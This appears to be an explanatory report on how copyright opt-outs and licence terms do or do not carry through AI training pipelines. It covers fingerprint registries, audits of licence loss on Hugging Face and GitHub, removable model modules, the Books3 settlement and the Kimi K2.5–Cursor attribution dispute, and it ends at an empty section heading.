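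To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their bits differ. A smaller or more compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three. Unrelated pictures would differ in 32 on average if every bit were random. The developer picks a threshold, such as 10, and the program treats two pictures as the same if they differ in that many positions or fewer.

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more wrong matches. The following hypothetical figures assume that the bits of unrelated pictures are as random as coin tosses, and that the developer is searching the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B for one registered picture.

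| Differing bits allowed | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Expected wrong matches in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 58 |
| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | about 1,300 |

Real pictures are less varied than coin tosses, because many have a bright sky above dark ground or a face in the middle. Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, the search would return about 5,850 wrong matches for each registered work.

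A larger registry produces more false matches. With 80 million registered works and the same false-match rate, each image in the dataset would wrongly match 80 entries on average. If the errors were spread evenly, a developer who deleted every match would have almost nothing left. To lose no more than 1% of the dataset to false matches, the developer would need a rate of about one in 8 billion.

Longer fingerprints help, and so does a second, more careful comparison of doubtful pairs. But the second comparison works best with the original picture, and the registry the EU is considering would not store the works themselves.

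### Cropping, editing and evasion

The simple hash above still works well after some changes. Darkening the whole picture, for example, usually preserves the order of brightness, so the bits stay the same. Cropping alters the hash much more because every square now covers a different part of the scene. A screenshot that includes the phone's buttons and the comments under the post has the same problem, unless software first crops it to the picture.

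Better fingerprints tolerate more changes to a work, but public claims about them are vague. Kluwer Copyright Blog writes that layered codes such as the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) recognise a work after compression, cropping and minor edits. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, calls the ISCC's hashing outdated and prone to false matches. Neither source gives an error rate, and Bitkom's members include companies that would have to do the checking. A convincing test would report missed copies and false matches at the same threshold, since a vendor can make either number look good by changing the threshold.

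A patient person could probably evade matching easily. The ISCC's software is open source, so they could keep making small changes to a picture and recomputing its code until it no longer matched. However, few people who repost a photograph have any reason to do this, and a developer who wants to ignore the registry doesn't have to check it.

### Watermarks that lead back to a lost manifest

An invisible watermark avoids the matching problem by putting an identifier in the picture. Before publication, software alters the pixels slightly to encode a number and stores the photographer's signed C2PA manifest in an online database under that number. If a platform strips the manifest from the picture, a developer's software can still read the number from the pixels, fetch the stored copy and find her `notAllowed` setting.

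The software still has to check that the recovered manifest belongs to the picture, because somebody could copy the watermark onto another picture. The manifest's exact hash won't match a resized copy, so the software can compare a thumbnail or a fingerprint instead.

C2PA calls this kind of link a *soft binding*, and a fingerprint can serve as one too. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:International Standard Content Code*, C2PA added the ISCC to its list of approved methods in May 2024, making it the first fingerprint on the list. Fingerprints are more useful than watermarks for most photographers, because nobody can add a watermark to copies that are already in circulation, and a fingerprint needs only the original file.

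### Spawning's list of addresses

Spawning's Do Not Train registry, the best-known opt-out registry, listed the web addresses of media files and did not recognise the pictures themselves. A developer's software could check addresses against the registry in large batches just before downloading. Spawning acknowledged that there was no effective way to register an instruction such as "never use any image that looks exactly like this one."

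This design avoided false matches and was cheap to run. But the photographer would have had to register every copy, including her own, the magazine's and those she had never found.

In March 2023 Spawning announced about 80 million opt-outs. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000 of them, about one in 2,000, came from people using Spawning's search tool. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as the stock agency Shutterstock.

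Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, promised to respect the opt-outs in Spawning's registry when it trained version 3. The registry was unusual in that a major developer had agreed in advance to consult it. But the effect on the training data was small. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts the 80 million at about 3% of the more than two billion images.

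Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, reports that the registry and Spawning's ai.txt format were discontinued after the company apparently stopped operating in summer 2025. The exact date is unclear, since the catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* records a new feature on the search site that September. IPTC's */ai.txt* found the ai.txt file at only 4 of 502 news publishers.

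A registry entry is useless once the registry stops responding to queries, unless somebody else has kept a copy of the list, whereas a notice in a file doesn't depend on the company that designed the format.

### ISCC codes and TDM·AI

TDM·AI, a protocol developed by the company Liccium, attaches the opt-out to the content. It uses the ISCC, which became an ISO standard in 2024 and covers text, images, audio and video.

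An ISCC combines several codes. One comes from descriptive metadata such as the title, one from the content itself, one from its meaning, and others from the file's raw bytes. If a magazine re-saves the photographer's picture, the byte codes no longer match, but the content code should stay close to the original.

STM's *Rights Reservation*, a page from the academic publishers' trade association, shows an entry containing the code, a title, the creator's name, a copyright notice, a licence link and the line `TDM reservation = 1`. *TDM·AI*, a paper for the 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs, adds signed credentials that identify whoever made the declaration. The protocol's makers explain in a dialogue published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that AI companies compare the registered codes with their training data and remove what matches.

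No AI company appears to have promised to consult TDM·AI. In January 2026 Keller described it as still under active development, and Bitkom called its adoption minimal. ISO has approved the identifier, but that probably doesn't oblige signatories of the EU's code of practice to consult TDM·AI, because the ISO standard doesn't define the opt-out. Liccium's Sebastian Posth has since tried another route. Le Meur (2026) told the group behind TDMRep, the website-based opt-out format, that Posth had drafted a way to keep TDMRep opt-outs in a decentralised registry. The IETF is unlikely to work on registries soon. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop broadly agreed to leave them out of its initial work.

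The same technology is already used for the opposite purpose in CommonsDB, which registers works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study*, by McCarthy, Keller and colleagues, explains that the registry uses ISCC codes with signed declarations. A developer could use it to find material that is safe to train on. But CommonsDB also lacks a permanent host institution, and the study lists finding one among the priorities up to July 2026.

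### Why text is harder

Text needs a registry more than pictures do, because plain text has nowhere to put metadata. It is also harder to recognise.

A common way to fingerprint text is to cut it into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measure how many runs two texts share. An 800-word article has 796 such runs. If a blog quotes an 80-word paragraph, the quotation has 76 of them, so the two texts overlap by less than 10%. A threshold low enough to catch this would also catch articles that only quote the same press release. The newspaper could register every paragraph separately, but that would make the registry much larger and create many more chances for a wrong match.

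Very short texts have the reverse problem. Two editors can easily write the same six-word headline, and a match then says little about copying.

A paraphrase may share no runs of text with the original, and a translation almost certainly won't. Software that compares meaning can still connect them to the original, but it will also connect two reporters' independent accounts of the same football match. Copyright protects each reporter's wording, not the result of the match. A registry that matched on meaning would therefore let whoever registered first object to the use of other people's articles.

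### Newton-Rex's argument

Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive who now runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, considers opt-outs hopeless. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), he argues that neither location-based nor embedded opt-outs can reliably control the copies of a work that appear in advertisements, videos and screenshots on other people's sites. A central directory with automatic recognition would not fix this, he says, because the software would miss modified versions, bootleg concert recordings, lyrics inside a song and screenshots of text.

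This is right about existing opt-outs, but too pessimistic about fingerprints. If an advertiser shrinks the photographer's picture and posts the copy on its website, a good fingerprint should still match it, and nothing on her own site could have identified it. Screenshots of text are also less of an obstacle than they look, since a developer can extract the words and fingerprint those.

Newton-Rex's other examples are much stronger. Registering a studio recording will usually not catch a stranger's cover version, because the melody is the same but the sound is different. Smart glasses might photograph a painting at an angle, half hidden behind a visitor. A registry can therefore cover many ordinary copies, but Newton-Rex's conclusion that no opt-out can *reliably* cover a work in every form still stands.

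The disagreement is about who should lose out when the software fails to recognise a copy. Under an opt-out system, that copy goes into the training data. Newton-Rex wants developers to ask first, which would keep it out. This would protect the photographer much better, but it would also exclude the large part of the web whose authors have never stated a preference and might not mind.

A registry reduces the work of opting out but doesn't remove it. Newton-Rex lists music on MySpace, SoundCloud, Spotify and several other services, sheet music with two publishing companies, and articles in various newspapers. Spawning's design required a separate entry for each of those copies. With fingerprints, one entry per recording or article might be enough, but the author must still register every past and future work, and must first learn that the registry exists.

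Many creators won't register their work. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. In a separate poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI companies must ask permission. The groups differ, and some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal, but the gap is still very large. Publishers and agencies could close part of it by registering whole catalogues, as they did with Spawning, though this helps the photographer only if her agency shares her view.

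### The EU's two projects

The European Commission commissioned a feasibility study of an opt-out registry in April 2025. Separately, the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) is working to improve access to copyright information in general.

Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the Commission's study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible. The study proposed starting with a pilot, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. According to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the registry would use ISCC fingerprints and work alongside existing opt-outs and identifiers.

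Keeping the registry voluntary matters legally. The Copyright Alliance, an American rightsholders' group, argues in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work* that opting out is a formality of the kind the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids as a condition of protection. A registry that authors had to use would considerably strengthen that objection. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the registry as a complementary option and names compliance with the convention as one of its aims.

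In the planned lookup, as Kluwer Copyright Blog describes it, the developer obtains the content, computes its code and then checks the registry. By then the developer has already made a copy, and Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a copy of this kind. The study also describes a check before downloading, but that check blocks whole web sources instead of using fingerprints. It would therefore miss the photographer's picture on somebody else's site, just as Common Crawl's list of objecting domains does.

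Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study* explains that EUIPO's CopyrightView project would connect existing databases of works and owners, with each database keeping control of its own data. Opt-outs are one possible use. In slides from December 2025, Temmink (2025) listed technical support for consolidating opt-outs, for example in a federated database, among the office's plans. OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, reports that an expert group will assess whether CopyrightView is feasible.

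Connected databases need an identifier to search for, so they would not by themselves recognise a stripped photograph. Once a fingerprint has identified a work, a developer could use them to find its owner, so the two projects complement each other fairly well. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* notice says the Commission will take EUIPO's work into account when deciding what to do next. Britain also considered a "do not train" registry, but the government shelved the wider opt-out proposal after respondents objected to the burden on creators.

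### False claims, and who keeps the registry running

Anyone with a copy of a picture can compute its fingerprint. Bitkom complains that Spawning did not verify ownership, so anybody could register somebody else's work. Signed credentials would at least show who made the claim but, like the signature on a manifest, would not prove ownership.

The study's registry would not decide who owns a work, according to Out-Law News, although the study discusses ways to handle disputes. This matters less if the registry accepts only objections. A false objection keeps a work out of some training sets, which inconveniences authors who want to be included and users of public-domain works that a stranger has registered, but a false permission could let a company train on a photographer's picture against her will. A registry that also stores permissions or sells licences, as some supporters hope, therefore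 needs much stricter checks on who is registering.

A registry also needs funding for as long as copies of the works circulate. STM, whose members would be among the main users, warns in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain. A public body such as EUIPO is less likely than a start-up to disappear. A federated design avoids putting every entry with one operator, but the search tool then depends on each national or industry registrar keeping its part up to date.

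STM's other concern is whether AI companies will comply. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports a similar finding by EUIPO, which compared the existing tools on more than 17 criteria and found none ideal, chiefly because they have no means of enforcement. A registry has the same weakness, since a company can avoid every objection in it by never querying it. For the registry to be effective, the EU would probably have to require model providers to query it under the AI Act, and then check their logs.

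## Dataset licences on their way into models and applications

The AI model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can find sentences with similar meanings. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Its Hugging Face page gives the licence as Apache-2.0. This licence is *permissive*, meaning that people can use and pass on the work for any purpose if they keep its notices, so a developer who sees that label has little reason to look further.

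A developer can't tell from the Apache label how the model's 21 declared training datasets are licensed. Nine have no declared licence, so by default their creators keep all rights. Another three have *share-alike* licences, which require people to offer anything they derive from the data on the same terms.

Unlike an opt-out, a dataset licence usually gives permission with conditions attached. To reach the people who build on an application, those conditions have to pass from the dataset to the model and then from the model to the application.

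### Three audits of Hugging Face and GitHub

Licence information is often missing or wrong before anyone trains a model. Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of training data, audited the licences of AI datasets. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, they found that many datasets had no explicit licence and that permissive labels did not always match the underlying sources. They used the term *licence laundering* for cases where a hosting platform's label allowed more than the dataset's creator had intended.

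A team led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada then traced licences through to applications in three audits published between September 2025 and July 2026. The same people did all three with similar tools, so the audits don't independently confirm one another.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licence tags of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They also checked that the code loaded or ran the model, because some programs mention a model only in a comment. They then looked up each linked pair of licences in a table of compatible and incompatible licences, and found conflicts in 17.5% of links from dataset to model and 35.5% of links from model to application.

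The February 2026 audit *Permissive-Washing* looked for the licence text. Even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include this text and the copyright notice. The researchers selected 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of three common permissive labels. They found the complete licence text in the files of only 4.2% of the models and even fewer of the datasets, but 91.9% of the applications. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations, seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

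The two websites probably cause much of this difference. On GitHub, developers conventionally put the licence in its own file, whereas on Hugging Face it is mainly a tag on the work's page. MiniLM has the tag but not the full text, so an application developer who wants to pass on the text can't get it from the model's page.

The researchers also followed the few copyright notices that existed. Of 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model, 16 preserved the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a model to an application, 121 did.

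The July 2026 audit *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and sorted the licences into categories by their conditions. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three works had no recognisable licence. For the other 87,639, the audit measured how often the application still had the dataset's licence category. The permissive category survived in 95.1% of cases, while every category with substantial restrictions survived in under 7%. Share-alike licences, for instance, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains.

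### Why the percentages differ

All three audits have a figure for the hop from model to application, and the figures look contradictory:

| Audit | Question about each link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, September 2025 | Do the two licences conflict? | 35.5% conflict |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, February 2026 | Does the application keep the model's copyright notice? | 5.75% keep it |
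| *Don't Trust the Label*, July 2026 | Does the application have the same category of licence? | 86.4% do |

These findings can all be correct. If a developer puts an Apache-licensed model into an Apache-licensed application and deletes the copyright notice, the licences still don't conflict and the category is unchanged. The samples also differ. The February figure covers only models with complete paperwork, while the July figure covers only chains in which all three works have a recognised licence.

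The 35.5% conflict rate also depends on the choice of compatibility table. Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two other tables and found conflict rates of 3.2% with one from the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% with one from an earlier academic study. Most of the difference comes from licences written for machine learning, which older tables cover poorly. Applications with permissive licences that used models with machine-learning licences accounted for 84.9% of the conflicts, so the 35.5% depends mainly on how one interprets that combination.

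The 95.1% survival rate of permissive labels also needs correcting, because about nine in ten application licences in the September audit were permissive. If every developer had chosen a licence without looking at the model or its data, permissive labels would still have "survived" about nine times in ten, so the rate is weak evidence that anyone passed a licence on. It mostly shows that application developers prefer permissive licences, which is also why the other categories have such low survival rates.

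Popular models strongly influence these results because every route from a dataset through a model to an application counts as a chain. MiniLM, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could alone account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the typical developer behaves.

Clarifying the licences of a few datasets could do a lot of good. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence used data without one. The image dataset ImageNet-1K, which has no declared licence, was used by 208 such models. If its maintainers stated clear terms, thousands of developers could stop guessing whether they have permission, though some would learn that they don't.

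### Two hops for a machine-learning licence

Machine-learning licences commonly allow most uses but forbid some, such as surveillance. In the July audit, when a dataset had a licence of this kind, the model had one too in 55.8% of cases. When a model had one, the application did in only 4.2%. If the two hops were independent, the chance of surviving both would be:

0.558 × 0.042 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%

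Out of 1,000 datasets' worth of restrictions, 558 would reach a model and about 23 an application.

The hops are probably not fully independent. The 4.2% includes models whose datasets had some other licence, and those models may attract different users. An application can also have a machine-learning licence by coincidence after the model has dropped the dataset's, which would make the end-to-end rate higher than the product. The calculation still shows where the loss occurs. Even if every model developer copied the dataset's licence, only 4.2% would reach applications at the same second-hop rate.

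*Copyleft* licences, which require derived software to stay under the same terms, show the opposite pattern. They were kept at the first hop in 0.9% of cases and at the second in 39.0%. Application developers have worked with copyleft for decades and have tools that warn them about it, but they have no comparable tools for a rule against surveillance. Of 321 licensed applications using the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 dropped its machine-learning licence, which covers the model's weights, not its training data.

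### A lost label is not always a breach

The audits cover only a small part of Hugging Face, since only 7.1% of its models declare their training datasets. Developers who declare their datasets may be more careful than the rest, in which case the true loss of licence conditions is larger than the audits found. They may also have more conditions to lose, because many of the other developers never disclose which licences apply. The audits can't show which is the case.

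The labels are also unreliable. Publishers enter them on Hugging Face, and nobody has to check them against the terms on the dataset's original website. In the July audit, a dataset tagged "other" counts as having no known licence, although it may have a detailed one of its own. The nine unlicensed datasets behind MiniLM are a good reason to investigate but don't prove that its developers lacked permission.

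Even when a dataset's licence label is accurate, a model developer may be free to choose a different licence for the model. If the law permits training without a licence, the dataset's conditions may not apply to the training. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as a copy or adaptation of its training data. *Permissive-Washing* therefore does not claim to determine whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model.

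The audits' findings on the second hop also call for caution because the audits identify an application by code that loads a model. Such code often contains just the model's name, and the user's computer downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. In that case, the developer has distributed only their own code, and its licence does not cover the model. A developer who packages the model with the application and leaves out its terms is much more likely to be in breach. According to Jewitt and colleagues, machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence.

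The missing information can still cause harm. The licence of the model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, forbids commercial use, but the July audit found that ai-gradio, an application that uses the model, has no recognisable licence. A company that wants to sell a product based on ai-gradio sees no sign of the restriction, even if the application's developer did nothing wrong.

### Conditions that a trained model cannot apply

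A company could keep images licensed only for non-commercial use in one folder and use only its other images for a paid product, but it can't separate the two sets this way once both have shaped a model's shared parameters.

If one of a model's 21 datasets is licensed for non-commercial use only, the developer can leave that dataset out, forbid commercial use of the whole model, or drop the condition. Forbidding commercial use would honour the condition but restrict everyone because of one source. The audits suggest that developers usually drop the condition.

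Combining conditions is harder still, because two licences may each require the model to carry their own terms and no others. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that looks for a licence compatible with everything upstream, and it found one for 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models. For the rest, changing the model's licence can't help, so the developer would have to choose different data.

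Training a separate model for every combination of permissions quickly becomes impractical, because each condition that may or may not apply doubles the number of combinations. Three conditions require eight models, and ten require 1,024. Nottingham and Krishnan report another concern from the workshop on AI opt-outs, which is that preferences change while a model is being trained or used.

### Removable modules

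One response is to build models that keep their sources apart. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on public data. Each data owner trains a copy of part of it, called an *expert*, on their own data while the rest of the model stays frozen. The researchers then combine all the experts into one model.

When the model processes a piece of text, a component called the router gives each expert a score and selects the highest-scoring ones. In simplified form, their combined output is:

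y = w₁M₁(x) + w₂M₂(x) + … + wₖMₖ(x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of a piece of text, Mᵢ(x) is the output of a selected expert, and wᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes the expert trained on it and that expert's row. The owner's data never changed the shared parts, so the remaining model is free of its influence, provided no copy of the data was in the public training set.

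Shi and colleagues tested this by removing an expert trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. The separation has moderate drawbacks. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points across a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on the same data without restrictions and with twice FlexOlmo's computing power. When the unrestricted model had the same computing power as FlexOlmo, it was trained on half the data and scored 46.3. Running a version with three experts took 2.5 times as much computation as running an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

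This addresses the problem of combinations, because the full FlexOlmo has seven removable experts, which give 128 combinations without further training. A company could put all its non-commercial data into one expert and turn it off for paying customers.

Removing an expert works less well when an individual author wants to withdraw. The news expert was trained on articles from many publishers, so removing it for one newspaper would also remove everyone else's articles unless the developer trained a new expert. That would cost less than starting over, since each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. But it would still be a large expense to remove one newspaper, and an unreasonable one to remove a single photograph.

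Before training starts, the developer also has to know which condition applies to each dataset. If a dataset lost its non-commercial label in an earlier redistribution, the developer will probably put it in the public part, and nobody can remove it from there. The researchers used a classifier to find FlexOlmo's news articles in Common Crawl text, and any article the classifier missed stayed in the public training set.

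Finally, anyone who has downloaded the full model can choose not to remove the expert. The researchers extracted near-copies of 0.7% of the mathematical documents they tested while the relevant expert was active, compared with 0.1% from a model that wasn't trained on them. They consider this a small risk but recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive data.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a method that takes less compute and trains the shared part and all the modules in a single run. They designed it to keep dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from users who don't need it. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as never training on its data. In their setting with five combinations of abilities, the method used a fifth of the compute needed to train separate models.

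However, the method has a weakness that matters more for licences than for dangerous knowledge. In the main experiment, training on a module's text also changed the shared part of the model about half the time. This is acceptable if the goal is only for the model to do badly on virology once the module is removed. But an author who refused permission for training can still object, because the shared part keeps changes that came from their work. FlexOlmo avoids this by freezing the shared part.

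### Checking consent at the time of use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a check when someone asks a model to generate something. Software would identify the artists and works named in the request and look them up in a registry of permissions. If any were missing, the software would refuse the request.

One example is a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own original material, but not with someone else's song. The software would therefore refuse the request and suggest how to change it. Such conditions are much more precise than a yes or no to training, and Grimes could change them later without anyone training a new model.

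The check works only if the request names somebody. A user who asks for "a sad piano ballad" gets music shaped by many recordings, none of which the software can look up. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can give consent for a whole genre, and that no one has established how accurately such a system could verify permissions or how well it would withstand users trying to trick it. They have proposed the design but not tested it.

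This would do little for most dataset licences, as MiniLM shows. The model converts sentences into numbers for a search tool, and no user ever asks it for something in the style of one of its 21 datasets. A condition about commercial use is a little easier to apply, because a company can ask its customers what they plan to do. But if a customer plans a commercial use, an ordinary model can't exclude the non-commercial data for that customer, so the company would have to refuse the request.

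The check becomes more useful when combined with removable modules. A company could establish that a customer is commercial and switch off the non-commercial expert for that customer. This could work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it would fail for a model that people download, since they could skip the check.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies often keep a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a product's components with their origins and licences. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets. A complete list for MiniLM would name all 21 datasets and show which have missing or share-alike licences. Compliance software could then raise a warning before a developer added the model to a product.

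According to *Don't Trust the Label*, both formats can describe a whole chain from dataset to application, but somebody currently has to write that list by hand. Tools for ordinary software find components by reading the files in which programmers list the packages they use. For AI, the datasets are usually named in tags on Hugging Face and the model is named somewhere in code on GitHub, and no existing tool links the two.

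The researchers propose generating the lists from existing metadata. They also want Hugging Face and GitHub to show upstream licences next to a model's own label and warn about conflicts. This would take fairly little work and would help with MiniLM, whose developers declared their datasets. But for more than nine in ten models, the generated list would contain no datasets. Where the metadata is wrong, the list would only make the mistake look more official.

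The best time to make a bill of materials is during training, when the developer still has the data and can record where it came from. But rightsholders can use a public list to identify whom to sue, so developers are unlikely to publish complete lists unless customers or the law require them to.

A bill of materials would also have to be passed on from the model to the application. Applications rarely keep a model's copyright notice even when it has one, and developers could omit a bill of materials just as easily. They are more likely to keep it if a company's purchasing rules or software block components without one. GitHub's much better record with licence texts suggests that platform conventions can make a large difference.

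### Books3 and the $1.5 billion settlement

Books3 was a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that it circulated under the permissive MIT licence. The rightsholders had not granted that licence, so the label gave nobody permission to copy the books. A bill of materials generated from the label would have repeated the error. Developers used the dataset to train models including Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT before the Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023.

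Anthropic, which used Books3, later paid a large sum over pirated books. One of its co-founders downloaded the dataset in early 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The company then took about five million files from LibGen, a larger pirate library, and at least two million from another, PiLiMi. Three authors sued the company in 2024.

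In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the authors' books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025) lists Books3 among the sources of the pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put the payment at roughly $3,000, before fees and costs, for each of 482,460 works. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works.

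The Anthropic settlement covers only books in the copies of LibGen and PiLiMi that the company downloaded, and it compensates for how the company got them, not for training on them or ignoring a licence. *Don't Trust the Label* is therefore not quite right to treat the settlement as the cost of laundering Books3. A developer who lawfully downloads a share-alike dataset and drops its terms faces a different legal claim, and the settlement's $3,000 figure is a poor guide to what that claim might cost.

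Books3 was left out for a reason closely connected to lost provenance. According to the law firm Benesch, Alsup thought that identifying its titles and authors could be too difficult, because the files were less complete and had less metadata. Books3 consisted of extracted text and filenames. For the other two libraries, Anthropic had catalogues with ISBNs, the standard identifiers for published books, and the authors' lawyers could use these to find copyright registrations.

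Anthropic used ISBNs and hashes to remove duplicate books, study how different kinds of books affected its models, and find collections that others had asked it to remove. This suggests that a large developer can track individual works before training when it has a reason to.

Many Books3 authors will still receive money because their books were also in the other libraries. Of 82 popular titles an expert tested, at least 65 appeared in each of the three collections. The overlap isn't complete, even for the plaintiffs. Anthropic downloaded Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief* from all three, but the court lists his *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* only among the Books3 downloads, which leaves it outside the settlement.

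## Model-weight licences and the case of Kimi K2.5 in Cursor

Developers of open-weight models also attach terms to them, usually in a licence file that people download with the weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, mostly wanted credit when it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It used the permissive MIT licence with one added sentence, which a user quoted on Cursor's forum in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

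Two months later, the model was part of Cursor, a product of that size. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the American company Anysphere. On 19 March 2026, it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi in the launch post, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

### An identifier in the network traffic

A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what an application sends over the internet. One request contained the model's internal identifier:

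`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

The "k2p5" evidently means K2.5, and "rl" means reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon did the same for Composer 2.

Moonshot's staff also investigated. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that they found that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. They then publicly questioned Cursor about licence compliance and payment. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff with the whole discovery, but most accounts credit Fynn.

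Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the origin the same day and said that about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

### A licence through the hosting partner

Cursor said it had complied with the licence through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation and described Cursor's access through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership".

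Cursor was clearly over the size threshold. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the limit. Cursor's compliance therefore depended on whether a private agreement had replaced the public term. Moonshot was free to make one, since a licensor can offer different terms to different users, but Fireworks could not have waived the requirement without Moonshot's approval.

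Moonshot's statement suggests that the company had approved the arrangement, but doesn't mention the display requirement. Moonshot may have waived the requirement in advance, or it may have decided afterwards that a large customer mattered more than a label. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies have not published the agreement.

The statement also describes only part of what happened. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Fireworks ran the model on practice tasks, while a separate training cluster updated the weights and sent the changes to Fireworks through shared storage. Cursor therefore seems to have worked on its own copy of Kimi K2.5 rather than only sending requests to a hosted one. The public licence would still apply to that copy unless the private agreement covered it too.

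### What Cursor changed and what users received

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's training on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. These changes do not remove the display requirement, because the added sentence covers derivative works and has no exception for heavily modified ones.

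The licence file could go from Moonshot to Cursor with the weights, but it had no obvious way to reach Cursor's users. A programmer who uses Composer 2 sends a request to a server and gets code back. The ordinary MIT terms require the notice to accompany "all copies or substantial portions" of the software, and the programmer receives neither. Moonshot's added sentence was meant to cover this last step, but it depended entirely on Cursor. Fireworks had the weights and could have required the label in its contract, but it did not control Cursor's interface.

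In a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. If a company discovers that origin late, replacing the model can be slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system.

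Cursor has since named Kimi K2.5 in its technical report and, on its *Composer* page, as the base of both Composer 2 and the newer Composer 2.5. This helps customers who look for the information, but a product page is arguably not the "user interface" that the public licence refers to. The label may soon be unnecessary for new models, since Cursor is training a larger one from scratch and told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

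### The stricter licence for Kimi K3

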